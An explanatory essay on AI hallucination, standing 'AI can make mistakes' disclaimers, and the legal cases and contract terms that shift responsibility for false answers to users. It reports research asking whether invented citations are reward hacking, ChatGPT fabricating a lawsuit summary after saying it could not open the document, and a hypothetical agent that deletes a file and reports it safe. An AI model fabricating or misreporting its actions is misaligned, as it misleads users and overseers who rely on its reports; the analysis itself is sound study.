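# How Users Get Used to AI Hallucination, and What Standing Disclaimers Do

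## Invented answers and the warnings shown beside them

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose. Each runs on a large language model, a program that is trained on a vast amount of text and produces its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Much of the output is correct, but some of it is false or refers to a book, court case or quotation that does not exist, and it reads like the rest. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for plausible output that is false or has no basis in any source. "Fabrication" is a plainer word for the same thing.

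Companies have responded by making hallucinations rarer and by adding warnings. The most familiar warning is a short, permanent notice that AI can make mistakes. One argument against this notice is that it may leave users to catch errors, even though they soon stop noticing it. They may then come to accept fabrication as part of the product and keep using the answers.

Users can find it hard to recognize an invented answer from its wording. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real dissertation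 dates from 2001, and none of the three got either the title or the year right. All three titles sound plausible for a computer scientist of that generation, so a user could find the errors only by looking up the dissertation, which would answer the question without the chatbot.

Some hallucinations contradict the user's prompt rather than facts about the outside world. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", one DeepSeek model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Others contradict the document the chatbot is supposed to be working from. For chatbots that speak for an organization, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, therefore count output as a hallucination when it is unfaithful to the relevant policy or evidence, such as when a shop's chatbot misstates the shop's returns policy.

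### Why a model guesses

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to text people have written, so that it gives high probability to similar text. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid bad output. Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination differently for each stage, and only the post-training explanation is about incentives.

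Start with pretraining, and suppose that the text contained no errors at all. One might expect the model to produce none. The proof that it will produce some anyway works by comparing two tasks: writing true statements, and merely telling true statements from false ones. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Now set a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random picks from E. The language model can serve as the judge: it passes a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call the judge's failure rate on this test err_iiv, for "is it valid". The rate at which the model itself writes errors then obeys

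err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it passes and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

For example, suppose the training text doesn't say when a certain person was born, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a date picked at random is wrong. This problem doesn't arise for facts that appear many times in the text, so models rarely get a country's capital wrong. For facts that follow no pattern, the theory predicts an error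 rate after pretraining at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Citations do not fit this theory very well. Authors publicize their work, so most references appear many times, and the theory would therefore predict few errors. In the peer-reviewed successor to the preprint, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that references have still been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. That may well be right, but it is a less precise explanation than the one for birthdays.

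Post-training removes some invented answers but not all of them. On this account, the rest persist because of how models are scored. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and nearly all benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right therefore expects p points from answering and zero from abstaining, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so models keep guessing.

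They propose stating the marking scheme in the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses t/(1−t) points, and abstaining scores zero. If p is the probability that its answer is correct, the expected score from answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. With t at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, and a model that bluffs will score lower than one that always abstains.

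Three of the preprint's four authors worked at OpenAI when it appeared, and the company drew a hopeful conclusion from it. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain, although accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no findable answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about incentives but not the conclusion. It argues that theoretical limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline of hallucination, which bad scoring then amplifies. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, and no theorem forbids building one. The practical question is how much usefulness a model loses for each error developers remove. In the experiment in *Rewarding Intellectual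 Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models, which suggests that the loss of usefulness can be modest.

Whether the reward causes invented citations is less settled. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve checkpoints (versions of openly available models saved at successive stages of training). A third of the questions called for well-known works, a third for real but seldom-cited ones, and a third for works that do not exist. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources greatly increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8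 percentage points. Longer answers, which leave more room for error, did not fully explain the increase, since asking for citations had a larger effect than asking only for length.

So far, these results fit the incentive account. Naboulsi also built a crude evaluator that used only surface features of citations and did not check whether the cited works exist. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mostly because that output cited more. But a prediction registered in advance, that fabrication would rise most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, failed. Instruction-following could explain the other results, since a model trained to follow instructions will produce sources when asked for them. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive account is "possibly, but not proven", and proving it would require changing the reward during training and observing the effect.

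Even on the cautious reading, developers have some control over how often their models guess. The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" is true, but it presents mistakes as a property of AI when they depend partly on how developers train and score their models.

### Error rates in 2026

Measured hallucination rates depend on how hard the questions are, whether the model can search the web, and which denominator the testers use, a choice that can mislead people.

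In a *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, such as which years General Santa Anna was vice president. They report accuracy and a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, so subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. They also tried a simple self-check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

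| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with self-check | Wrong, with self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

(The subtraction uses rounded scores, so any entry may be off by a point. The models ran on default settings, and the authors do not offer this as a controlled contest between companies.)

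Claude Opus 4.5 comes last on accuracy, twelve points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4. If a point is deducted for each wrong answer, it ranks above both, because it declined to answer a third of the questions. The self-check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from the other. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a company that adopted it would fall on any leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. The results clearly show that such rankings give companies a reason not to use the self-check, but they don't show whether any company decided against it for that reason.

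Newer models do better, though on a different test. AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures AI models. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, a news item, reports that the benchmark has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and that GPT-5.5 was more accurate than its peers but declined to answer less often. The main index gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. If the index is the average mark times a hundred, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%.

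The same benchmark publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis (2025) defines as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, leaving out right answers. Fable 5.1 answered 24% of all the questions wrongly, but its hallucination rate is about 73%. This means that when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 73% of the time and declined the rest. The best hallucination rate on the list, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that few people would want as an expert adviser. It must have declined about 99 in every 100 of the questions it didn't get right.

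Earlier studies collected by Naboulsi report invented-reference rates of 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4 on academic queries, and between 17% and 33% for commercial legal research tools in 2025. The legal rates are the most worrying because those tools search a database of cases before they answer. Naboulsi's own rate of 56.7% comes from models much smaller than the commercial flagships, and a third of the questions had no correct citation to find, so it is not a good estimate of the rate ChatGPT users encounter.

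All these numbers probably overstate the error rate in everyday use. Test designers want questions that current models get wrong, while ordinary users ask many easy ones. But a user who gets twenty good answers in a row has reason to stop checking, and may then miss a wrong answer written just as confidently.

### Four places for a warning

A user may first see a warning in the sign-up notice, a screen that appears when someone opens an account or first uses the product. The notice can run to several sentences, but it appears before the user has seen any answers, and one click dismisses it. The terms of service are a contract that few people read, and their statements about accuracy matter mainly for who bears the loss when an answer is false.

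The standing disclaimer is a fixed notice beside the box where the user types, shown with every answer whatever its content. In February 2024, the chatbot Hugging Chat carried the notice "Generated content may be inaccurate or false", according to Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, one of a set of design examples. Blanchard and colleagues cite a shorter version, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", as a typical generic warning.

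Microsoft lists the Hugging Chat disclaimer under a guideline that asks designers to make clear how well a system can do what it does. Taken literally, the disclaimer does not meet that guideline, because it includes neither an error rate nor the subjects in which errors are common. "May be inaccurate" would be true of a system that got one answer in ten thousand wrong and of one that got half wrong. Microsoft also says that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with real users.

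A standing disclaimer has a further weakness that better wording could not fix. It appears beside every answer, right or wrong, so seeing it should not change a user's estimate of whether a particular answer is true. Newcomers can learn from it that errors happen, but after that it is only a reminder.

The remaining kind can do more, at least in principle. An in-answer caveat is a caution that the model writes into a particular answer: that it is not a doctor, say, or that it could not confirm a date. It can appear where the risk is high and stay away where the risk is low. Whether it does so is a matter of how the developer has trained the model, and the user has no way of telling a caveat left out because the answer is safe from a caveat left out because the company no longer trains for it. (Experiments on whether any of these warnings alter behavior have given mixed results, with general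 warnings doing worst.)

### The medical caveat, and what became of it

Researchers have counted caveats most carefully in medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. The questions came from what people type into search engines and symptom checkers, with 100 in each of five categories: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health, and test results. Models that accept images were also shown 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin. Each model received each item three times, in early 2025. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it stated outright that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so "Consult your physician" did not count.

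Among models released in 2022, 26.3% of text answers had such a disclaimer. The share fell to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

The 2022 figure of 26.3% comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and averages very different rates across topics. The model attached a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but, even then, to only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions. The later fall does not seem to result from adding other companies' models to the sample, since the rate also fell among OpenAI's own models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. The rate was also zero for xAI's Grok 3, and about 2% each for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

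Disclaimers on medical images fell less than the headline figures suggest. Sharma and colleagues report a drop from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but in their own breakdown for 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A plain average over that year's four models is roughly 10%, about half the 2023 level.

Nobody outside the companies can say why the caveats disappeared. On images, the more accurate models had fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Developers may have dropped the caveats as they gained confidence in their products, or the two trends may be unrelated and have coincided over the same three years.

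*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) seems to show the opposite. The study put 227 real patients' queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025, collecting 908 answers. About 97% of the answers referred the patient to a medical professional, and fewer than 1% had neither a referral nor a disclaimer. All four models gave more urgent advice for more urgent cases.

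Most of the gap comes from what each study counted. Reis used one five-point scale for disclaimers and referrals together. An answer scored 1 for no caution, 2 for a general disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor", 3 for advice to see a doctor if things get worse, 4 for advice to see a doctor, and 5 for advice to do so urgently. Reis recorded only the highest category present, so an answer that contained both "I am not a doctor" and "make an appointment" scored 4, the same as an answer that contained only the second. The results therefore don't show how many answers carried a disclaimer in Sharma and colleagues' sense.

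Both studies tested Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers, while Reis found that 89% of its answers made an explicit or urgent referral. These findings are compatible, because a model can send people to the doctor nearly every time without ever mentioning its own limits.

The questions differed too. Reis kept only queries in which a patient described undiagnosed symptoms, had seen nobody about them and wanted guidance, which excluded 773 of the 1,000 candidates. Nearly anyone would tell such a person to see a doctor. A referral is less automatic for many of the search-engine questions in the earlier study, such as those about drug interactions or laboratory values. The scoring is also somewhat noisy, since GPT-4o rated the answers, including its own, and agreed only moderately with human doctors on some models' output.

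For the argument about warnings, the difference between the two kinds of caution matters more than the percentages. "See a doctor" is advice about the patient's condition, which even a flawless medical encyclopedia would give, and not a warning that the answer might be invented. It still directs the reader to someone who could catch the error, so the loss is smaller than the fall from 26.3% to 0.97% suggests. But the statement that the model is unqualified has largely disappeared from the answers in Sharma and colleagues' test. Both studies accessed the models through programming interfaces rather than the companies' apps, so neither counted the line beside the prompt box. Where the caveat has disappeared from the answers, that line is often the only caution about the model itself that users see during a conversation.

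### The claim as a chain

The case against the standing disclaimer consists of several claims. Each depends on the one before, and not all of them need the same evidence.

A notice that answers may be false lets the company treat checking them as the user's responsibility. This checking, called verification, means comparing an answer with another source. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a person can attempt verification and still miss the error, so a duty to check does not reliably protect users. Whether the notice really shifts responsibility depends on the law and on how people assign blame, not on whether anyone reads it.

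Next, users respond less to the warning with repetition. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence, and a line of small grey text that never changes seems very likely to cause it. This step assumes that users noticed the line at first. If they never did, they had no response to weaken, and the notice failed simply because they didn't see it.

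The broader claim is that users get used to the errors as well as the notice. They come to expect fabrication and stop treating it as a reason for alarm or for checking. This can fairly be called acclimatization. It differs from habituation to the notice, since a user could be tired of the notice and still be shocked by an invented court case. The notice might contribute to acclimatization because users learn from it in advance that fabrication happens. Experience with the product might have the same effect without any notice, and it is hard to tell the two causes apart.

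Meanwhile, people continue to rely on the answers, meaning that they let them affect what they decide or do. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, while overreliance means acting on wrong ones. The claim holds only if people overrely on answers, and specifically if they know that errors are common and use unchecked answers anyway. This could be true even if the account of habituation were false, since checking takes effort and most answers turn out to be right. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study in their review measured reliance but few measured whether users had doubts, so the steps between doubt and reliance are mostly inferred.

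The last step is the most speculative and, if true, the most serious. Companies increasingly sell agents, which are AI systems that answer questions but can also act through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. An agent can do worse things than invent a reference. It can delete a file it was told to keep and then report that the file is safe. People who have learned to tolerate fabrication may tolerate this too. Psychologists call one possible mechanism the generalization of habituation, in which a response weakened by a repeated stimulus also weakens for similar stimuli. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a similar process in groups, the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard because nothing bad has yet followed. Neither idea comes from the study of chatbots, and it is an open question whether users see a false footnote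 and a false report about a deleted file as similar enough for tolerance of one to carry over to the other.

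## How the warnings move responsibility to the user

When the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT in May 2023, the line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", according to a court filing by OpenAI. By March 2025, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, it read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The newer line no longer mentions the subjects in which errors occur, and it adds an instruction for the user to check important information.

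A user who ignored the instruction to check answers is in a weaker position when one turns out to be false. Because of the notice, the company can say that the user knew about the risk. The contract the user accepted when opening the account does not promise accuracy and makes the user responsible for the consequences. If an invented figure ends up in a loan application, the company can argue that the failure was the user's, even though the model produced the figure, because the user agreed to bear the risk and skipped the check that would have caught the error.

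Whether the reasoning works depends on who was harmed, how, and in which country. It is strongest on paper, in the contracts.

### What users agree to

In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses by subject, such as ownership, liability and use of data. On broadly similar terms, all nine providers give the user rights in the output and make the user responsible for whether it is correct and lawful.

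The terms differ mainly in how much the user might have to pay. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's terms make use of its services "solely at your own risk", in capital letters, and cap the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. If that cap held up in court, a free user who lost $5,000 because of a false answer could recover at most $100. Replit, an online programming platform, accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of content and requires users to indemnify it, which means covering losses it suffers because of how they used the platform. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, requires users to indemnify it against claims about their inputs and outputs.

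Anthropic also supplies its service "as is". In an American sale of goods, those words are normally enough to exclude the implied warranties, which are unwritten promises that a product is of ordinary quality and fit for its purpose. It isn't settled whether a chatbot subscription counts as a sale of goods, which may be one reason companies also list the exclusions at length.

OpenAI indemnifies its business customers against certain claims over output. But it withdraws that protection from a customer who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features, and the customer may then have to pay for the loss.

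Anthropic's clause also covers "Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems, so the terms already apply to agents. Treude objects that such contracts treat handing over a task as ordinary use of a tool, however much the agent did unsupervised. He also found that the duties rarely appear in the product, and that developers may see them only when they create an account. His study examines only the text of the contracts, though, and a court might not enforce every clause.

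Microsoft's terms for Copilot, its consumer chatbot, were blunter than any of these. The version that Microsoft (2025) brought into effect on 24 October 2025 does contain the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." The same document tells users to check information before they make decisions or act on it, and not to rely on Copilot for important advice. Microsoft gives no warranty of any kind, not even that a response won't defame somebody, and users who share a response are solely responsible for doing so. They also agree to indemnify the company against claims arising from their use, and those in the United States agree to binding arbitration, which keeps most disputes out of court. (The terms don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office software, unless that product says so.)

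After users spotted the sentence about entertainment, Microsoft replied that Copilot is meant for all uses, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026). It also conceded that the wording needs updating, as ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* reports. But if Microsoft deleted only that sentence, users would still have no warranty and would still have to pay if an answer they passed on led someone to sue the company.

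### Walters v. OpenAI

The ruling most favorable to the notices came from a Georgia state court in May 2025. A writer for the website AmmoLand.com, Riehl, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. According to *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet connection and could not retrieve documents, but after he tried several times it produced a summary anyway. This summary said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

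The court ruled against Walters before trial for three reasons, any of which would have been enough. The warnings mattered to two of them. The third was that Walters admitted the output had done him no damage.

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. The court asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read the disclaimers. ChatGPT had also told him it couldn't open the document, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. The court held that such a reader would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it" (quoted on Eric Goldman's blog in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). It thus treated the warning that answers may be false as a reason to expect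 users to check them.

Walters had to show at least negligence, but he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done in OpenAI's place. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. The court counted the warnings as further evidence of care. Walters argued that releasing a product known to fabricate was negligent in itself. The court answered that this would be strict liability, which holds a company liable however careful it has been, and that nobody could operate a language model under that rule. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. He could not prove this because he had not shown even negligence.

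Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* concludes that OpenAI's disclaimer effectively refuted any claim that a reasonable reader would treat the output as fact. That goes further than the ruling. Riehl had seen every kind of warning described in the previous section: a notice at login, the terms of use, the line under the text box, and caveats in the conversation itself. He also had the real complaint. The case therefore doesn't show what effect the line under the text box alone would have had on a reader who knew nothing about the lawsuit. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the plaintiff's claim was so weak that there is little to learn from the opinion, though he notes that if disclaimers were enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this type would be pointless.

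The case also shows that "moving responsibility to the user" isn't always the right description. Riehl, the user, lost nothing. If Walters had lost his job over the accusation, the court's reading of the output would have left him with the loss, even though he was not part of the conversation and had no chance to check anything.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, asks whether courts will keep giving disclaimers this much weight as people come to trust AI more. Under a reasonable-reader test, the answer depends on users' habits. If users come to treat chatbots as authoritative, they will read a false accusation as a statement of fact, and the disclaimer will count for less. But if they come to expect fabrication, they will assume the chatbot made the accusation up, and the company will be safer from liability because its own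 product has accustomed them to errors.

### Users who could have checked

In Canada, a user who lost money by relying on a chatbot did better. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights to Toronto and back. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, and awarded the difference, plus interest and fees.

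Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to have to double-check one part of a company's website against another.

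*Moffatt* doesn't settle whether a disclaimer protects a company, though people often cite it as proof that one won't, and Blanchard and colleagues use it in arguing that the protection appears limited. The decision doesn't mention any warning on the chatbot. Air Canada said its contract terms gave it a defense but never produced them, so the tribunal did not rule on whether such terms work. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and a prominent notice is meant to make that reliance unreasonable. It is also unclear whether the chatbot's error was a hallucination. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the cause may have been a badly written script.

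In 2026, a German court ruled against Google after two Munich publishers found that its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, linked them to scams. Google argued that users could verify the summaries by following the source links. The court rejected this because the summaries would be pointless if users had to check every answer, as Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reports. It also held that an overview is Google's own statement, whereas an ordinary search result only points to someone else's. According to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026), the judges noted that the overview made no reference to unreliable content, so an explicit warning there might have helped Google's case. The ruling came from a regional court, and Google is contesting it, as So (2026) reports in *Google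 pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

The Georgia and Munich courts disagree about what an AI answer is for. The Georgia court expects a reasonable user to verify the answer before believing it, while the Munich court reasons that a summary doesn't serve its purpose if readers must verify it, since they read it to avoid reading the sources. The difference between the products explains some of the disagreement. People who type a question to a chatbot know what it is, but an overview appears above the search results whether or not they wanted one.

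American courts may soon face a harder case than Walters's. Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault, child abuse and shooting a man in the leg, among other things. Google does not contend that any of it is true. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). Delaware courts consider only whether the alleged facts are conceivable at this stage, so the decision is little guide to who will win.

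The alleged audience in Starbuck's case is far larger than in *Walters*, where the only reader didn't believe what he read. Starbuck says that at least two people approached him about false statements, and that, according to output from Google's AI, such statements were shown to 2,843,917 different users. Google objected that Starbuck can't accuse the AI of constant invention and then rely on it for the number. The objection is fair, and the number may well be a hallucination, but the judge held that she could not assume so before hearing evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational" because it uses the chatbot's own alleged output as evidence against Google. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements, and that case settled in August 2025 without a ruling on disclaimers.

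The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, offers people in Walters's position a different argument. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and got a false story in which he had murdered two of his sons. The story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. The privacy organization noyb complained on his behalf to the Norwegian regulator in March 2025. noyb argues in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and that a company can't meet this duty by warning that the data may be wrong. noyb says that in an earlier case OpenAI replied that it could block false data from appearing in answers to certain prompts but could not correct it. OpenAI responded that Holmen's complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which has since gained web search.

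A task force of European regulators had already supported noyb's legal point in May 2024. It thought that telling users about possible errors was useful but did not satisfy the accuracy principle. The Cross-Border Data Forum stresses that these were "preliminary views", and OpenAI could argue that Article 5 asks for "every reasonable step" rather than perfection. Holmen's complaint has since moved to the Irish regulator, and noyb still lists it as pending.

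### A fault that buyers expect

Users injured by a false answer may turn instead to product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Such a claim depends on what counts as a defect.

One traditional American answer is the consumer-expectations test. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the law that many courts follow, treats a product as unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given what the community commonly knows about it. The *Restatement* gives the example of good whiskey, which is not defective merely because it makes some people drunk, since everyone knows that it does. Whiskey would be defective if it contained a dangerous amount of fusel oil, which ordinary consumers don't expect.

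An AI company could argue that hallucination, like drunkenness from alcohol, is a known risk of the product. The press has covered it for years and the company mentions it beside every answer, so an ordinary consumer expects it and the product is not defective. This argument is uncomfortable because it means the maker owes less for a fault as the fault becomes better known, and a company could, in principle, reduce its liability by publicizing the fault itself.

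The argument has weak points. A person who knows that chatbots get dates wrong may not expect an invented drug dose. Many states also use a different test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) adds that a warning is generally no substitute for a safer design that is reasonably available. Under that test, an injured user's lawyer would want the jury to hear about the self-check that Kalai and colleagues tried, and the company's lawyer would point out that it also reduced the number of right answers.

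A user who sues under product liability must first persuade a court that an answer is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that product liability does not apply to the ideas and information in a book. In a 2025 case about Character.AI, a role-playing chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled, so that distinction remains untested. A court could treat an invented dose either as false information or as the result of a design that rewards guessing.

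The European Union has settled some of these questions in Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what a particular user had been told. According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 15 prevents a company from limiting or excluding its liability to an injured person by contract. A $100 liability cap or an "at your own risk" clause would therefore have no effect on a claim under the directive.

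But the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and data loss, with exceptions for things used professionally. It does not cover pure economic loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. For false answers and agents' mistakes, these limits would probably have the following results, though no court has yet ruled on any of them.

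| What happens | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A user takes a wrong dose and falls ill | Yes, if the answer counts as part of the product |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes a firm's customer records | No, because the data are professional |
| A traveller pays full fare after bad advice about refunds | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A chatbot falsely calls someone a murderer | No, unless it causes a recognized psychological injury |

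Even the first row is doubtful, because the preamble also states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable under the old directive for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company will argue that its answers are like the column, while an injured user will respond that the answer was generated by software, which is a product.

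Article 13 lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. A company that is barred from excluding its liability by contract can therefore still argue that the user was partly at fault for seeing "Check important info" and not checking.

### Notices required by law

Most companies show the standing disclaimer by choice. New York bill S 934, introduced at the start of the 2025–26 session, proposed requiring anyone who operates a generative AI system to display a conspicuous notice that its output may be inaccurate.

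This differs from most disclosure rules legislatures have passed, which concern what the user is dealing with and not whether it is accurate. Blanchard and colleagues note that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that users be informed and that AI-generated content be identifiable. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reminders that the user is not talking to a human. California requires healthcare providers that use generative AI for clinical messages to patients to say so and explain how to reach a person.

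A compulsory accuracy notice would reach users of products that now carry none, but it might also help the companies. Cigarette warnings are the obvious precedent. Congress made them compulsory on packets in 1965, and in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) the Supreme Court held that the federal labeling law, as amended in 1969, barred smokers from suing on the ground that later advertisements should have contained stronger warnings. A state law on chatbots would not have the same effect, because the cigarette ruling depended on federal law overriding state law. But a company that displayed the required wording could more easily argue to a jury that it had given adequate warning.

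### Cautious notices and confident advertising

Companies that write "can make mistakes" under the text box describe the same product quite differently when selling it. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* argues that developers lure users with grandiose claims and then disclaim responsibility for the product in the warranty section. Copilot's terms open by welcoming the user to "your personal AI companion" and later warn against relying on it for important advice.

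American regulators have acted against advertising claims about AI services. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed like a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to assess its legal output. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify past subscribers of the service's limits, and to stop claiming that the service performs like a professional unless the company has evidence. The FTC finalized the order in early 2025.

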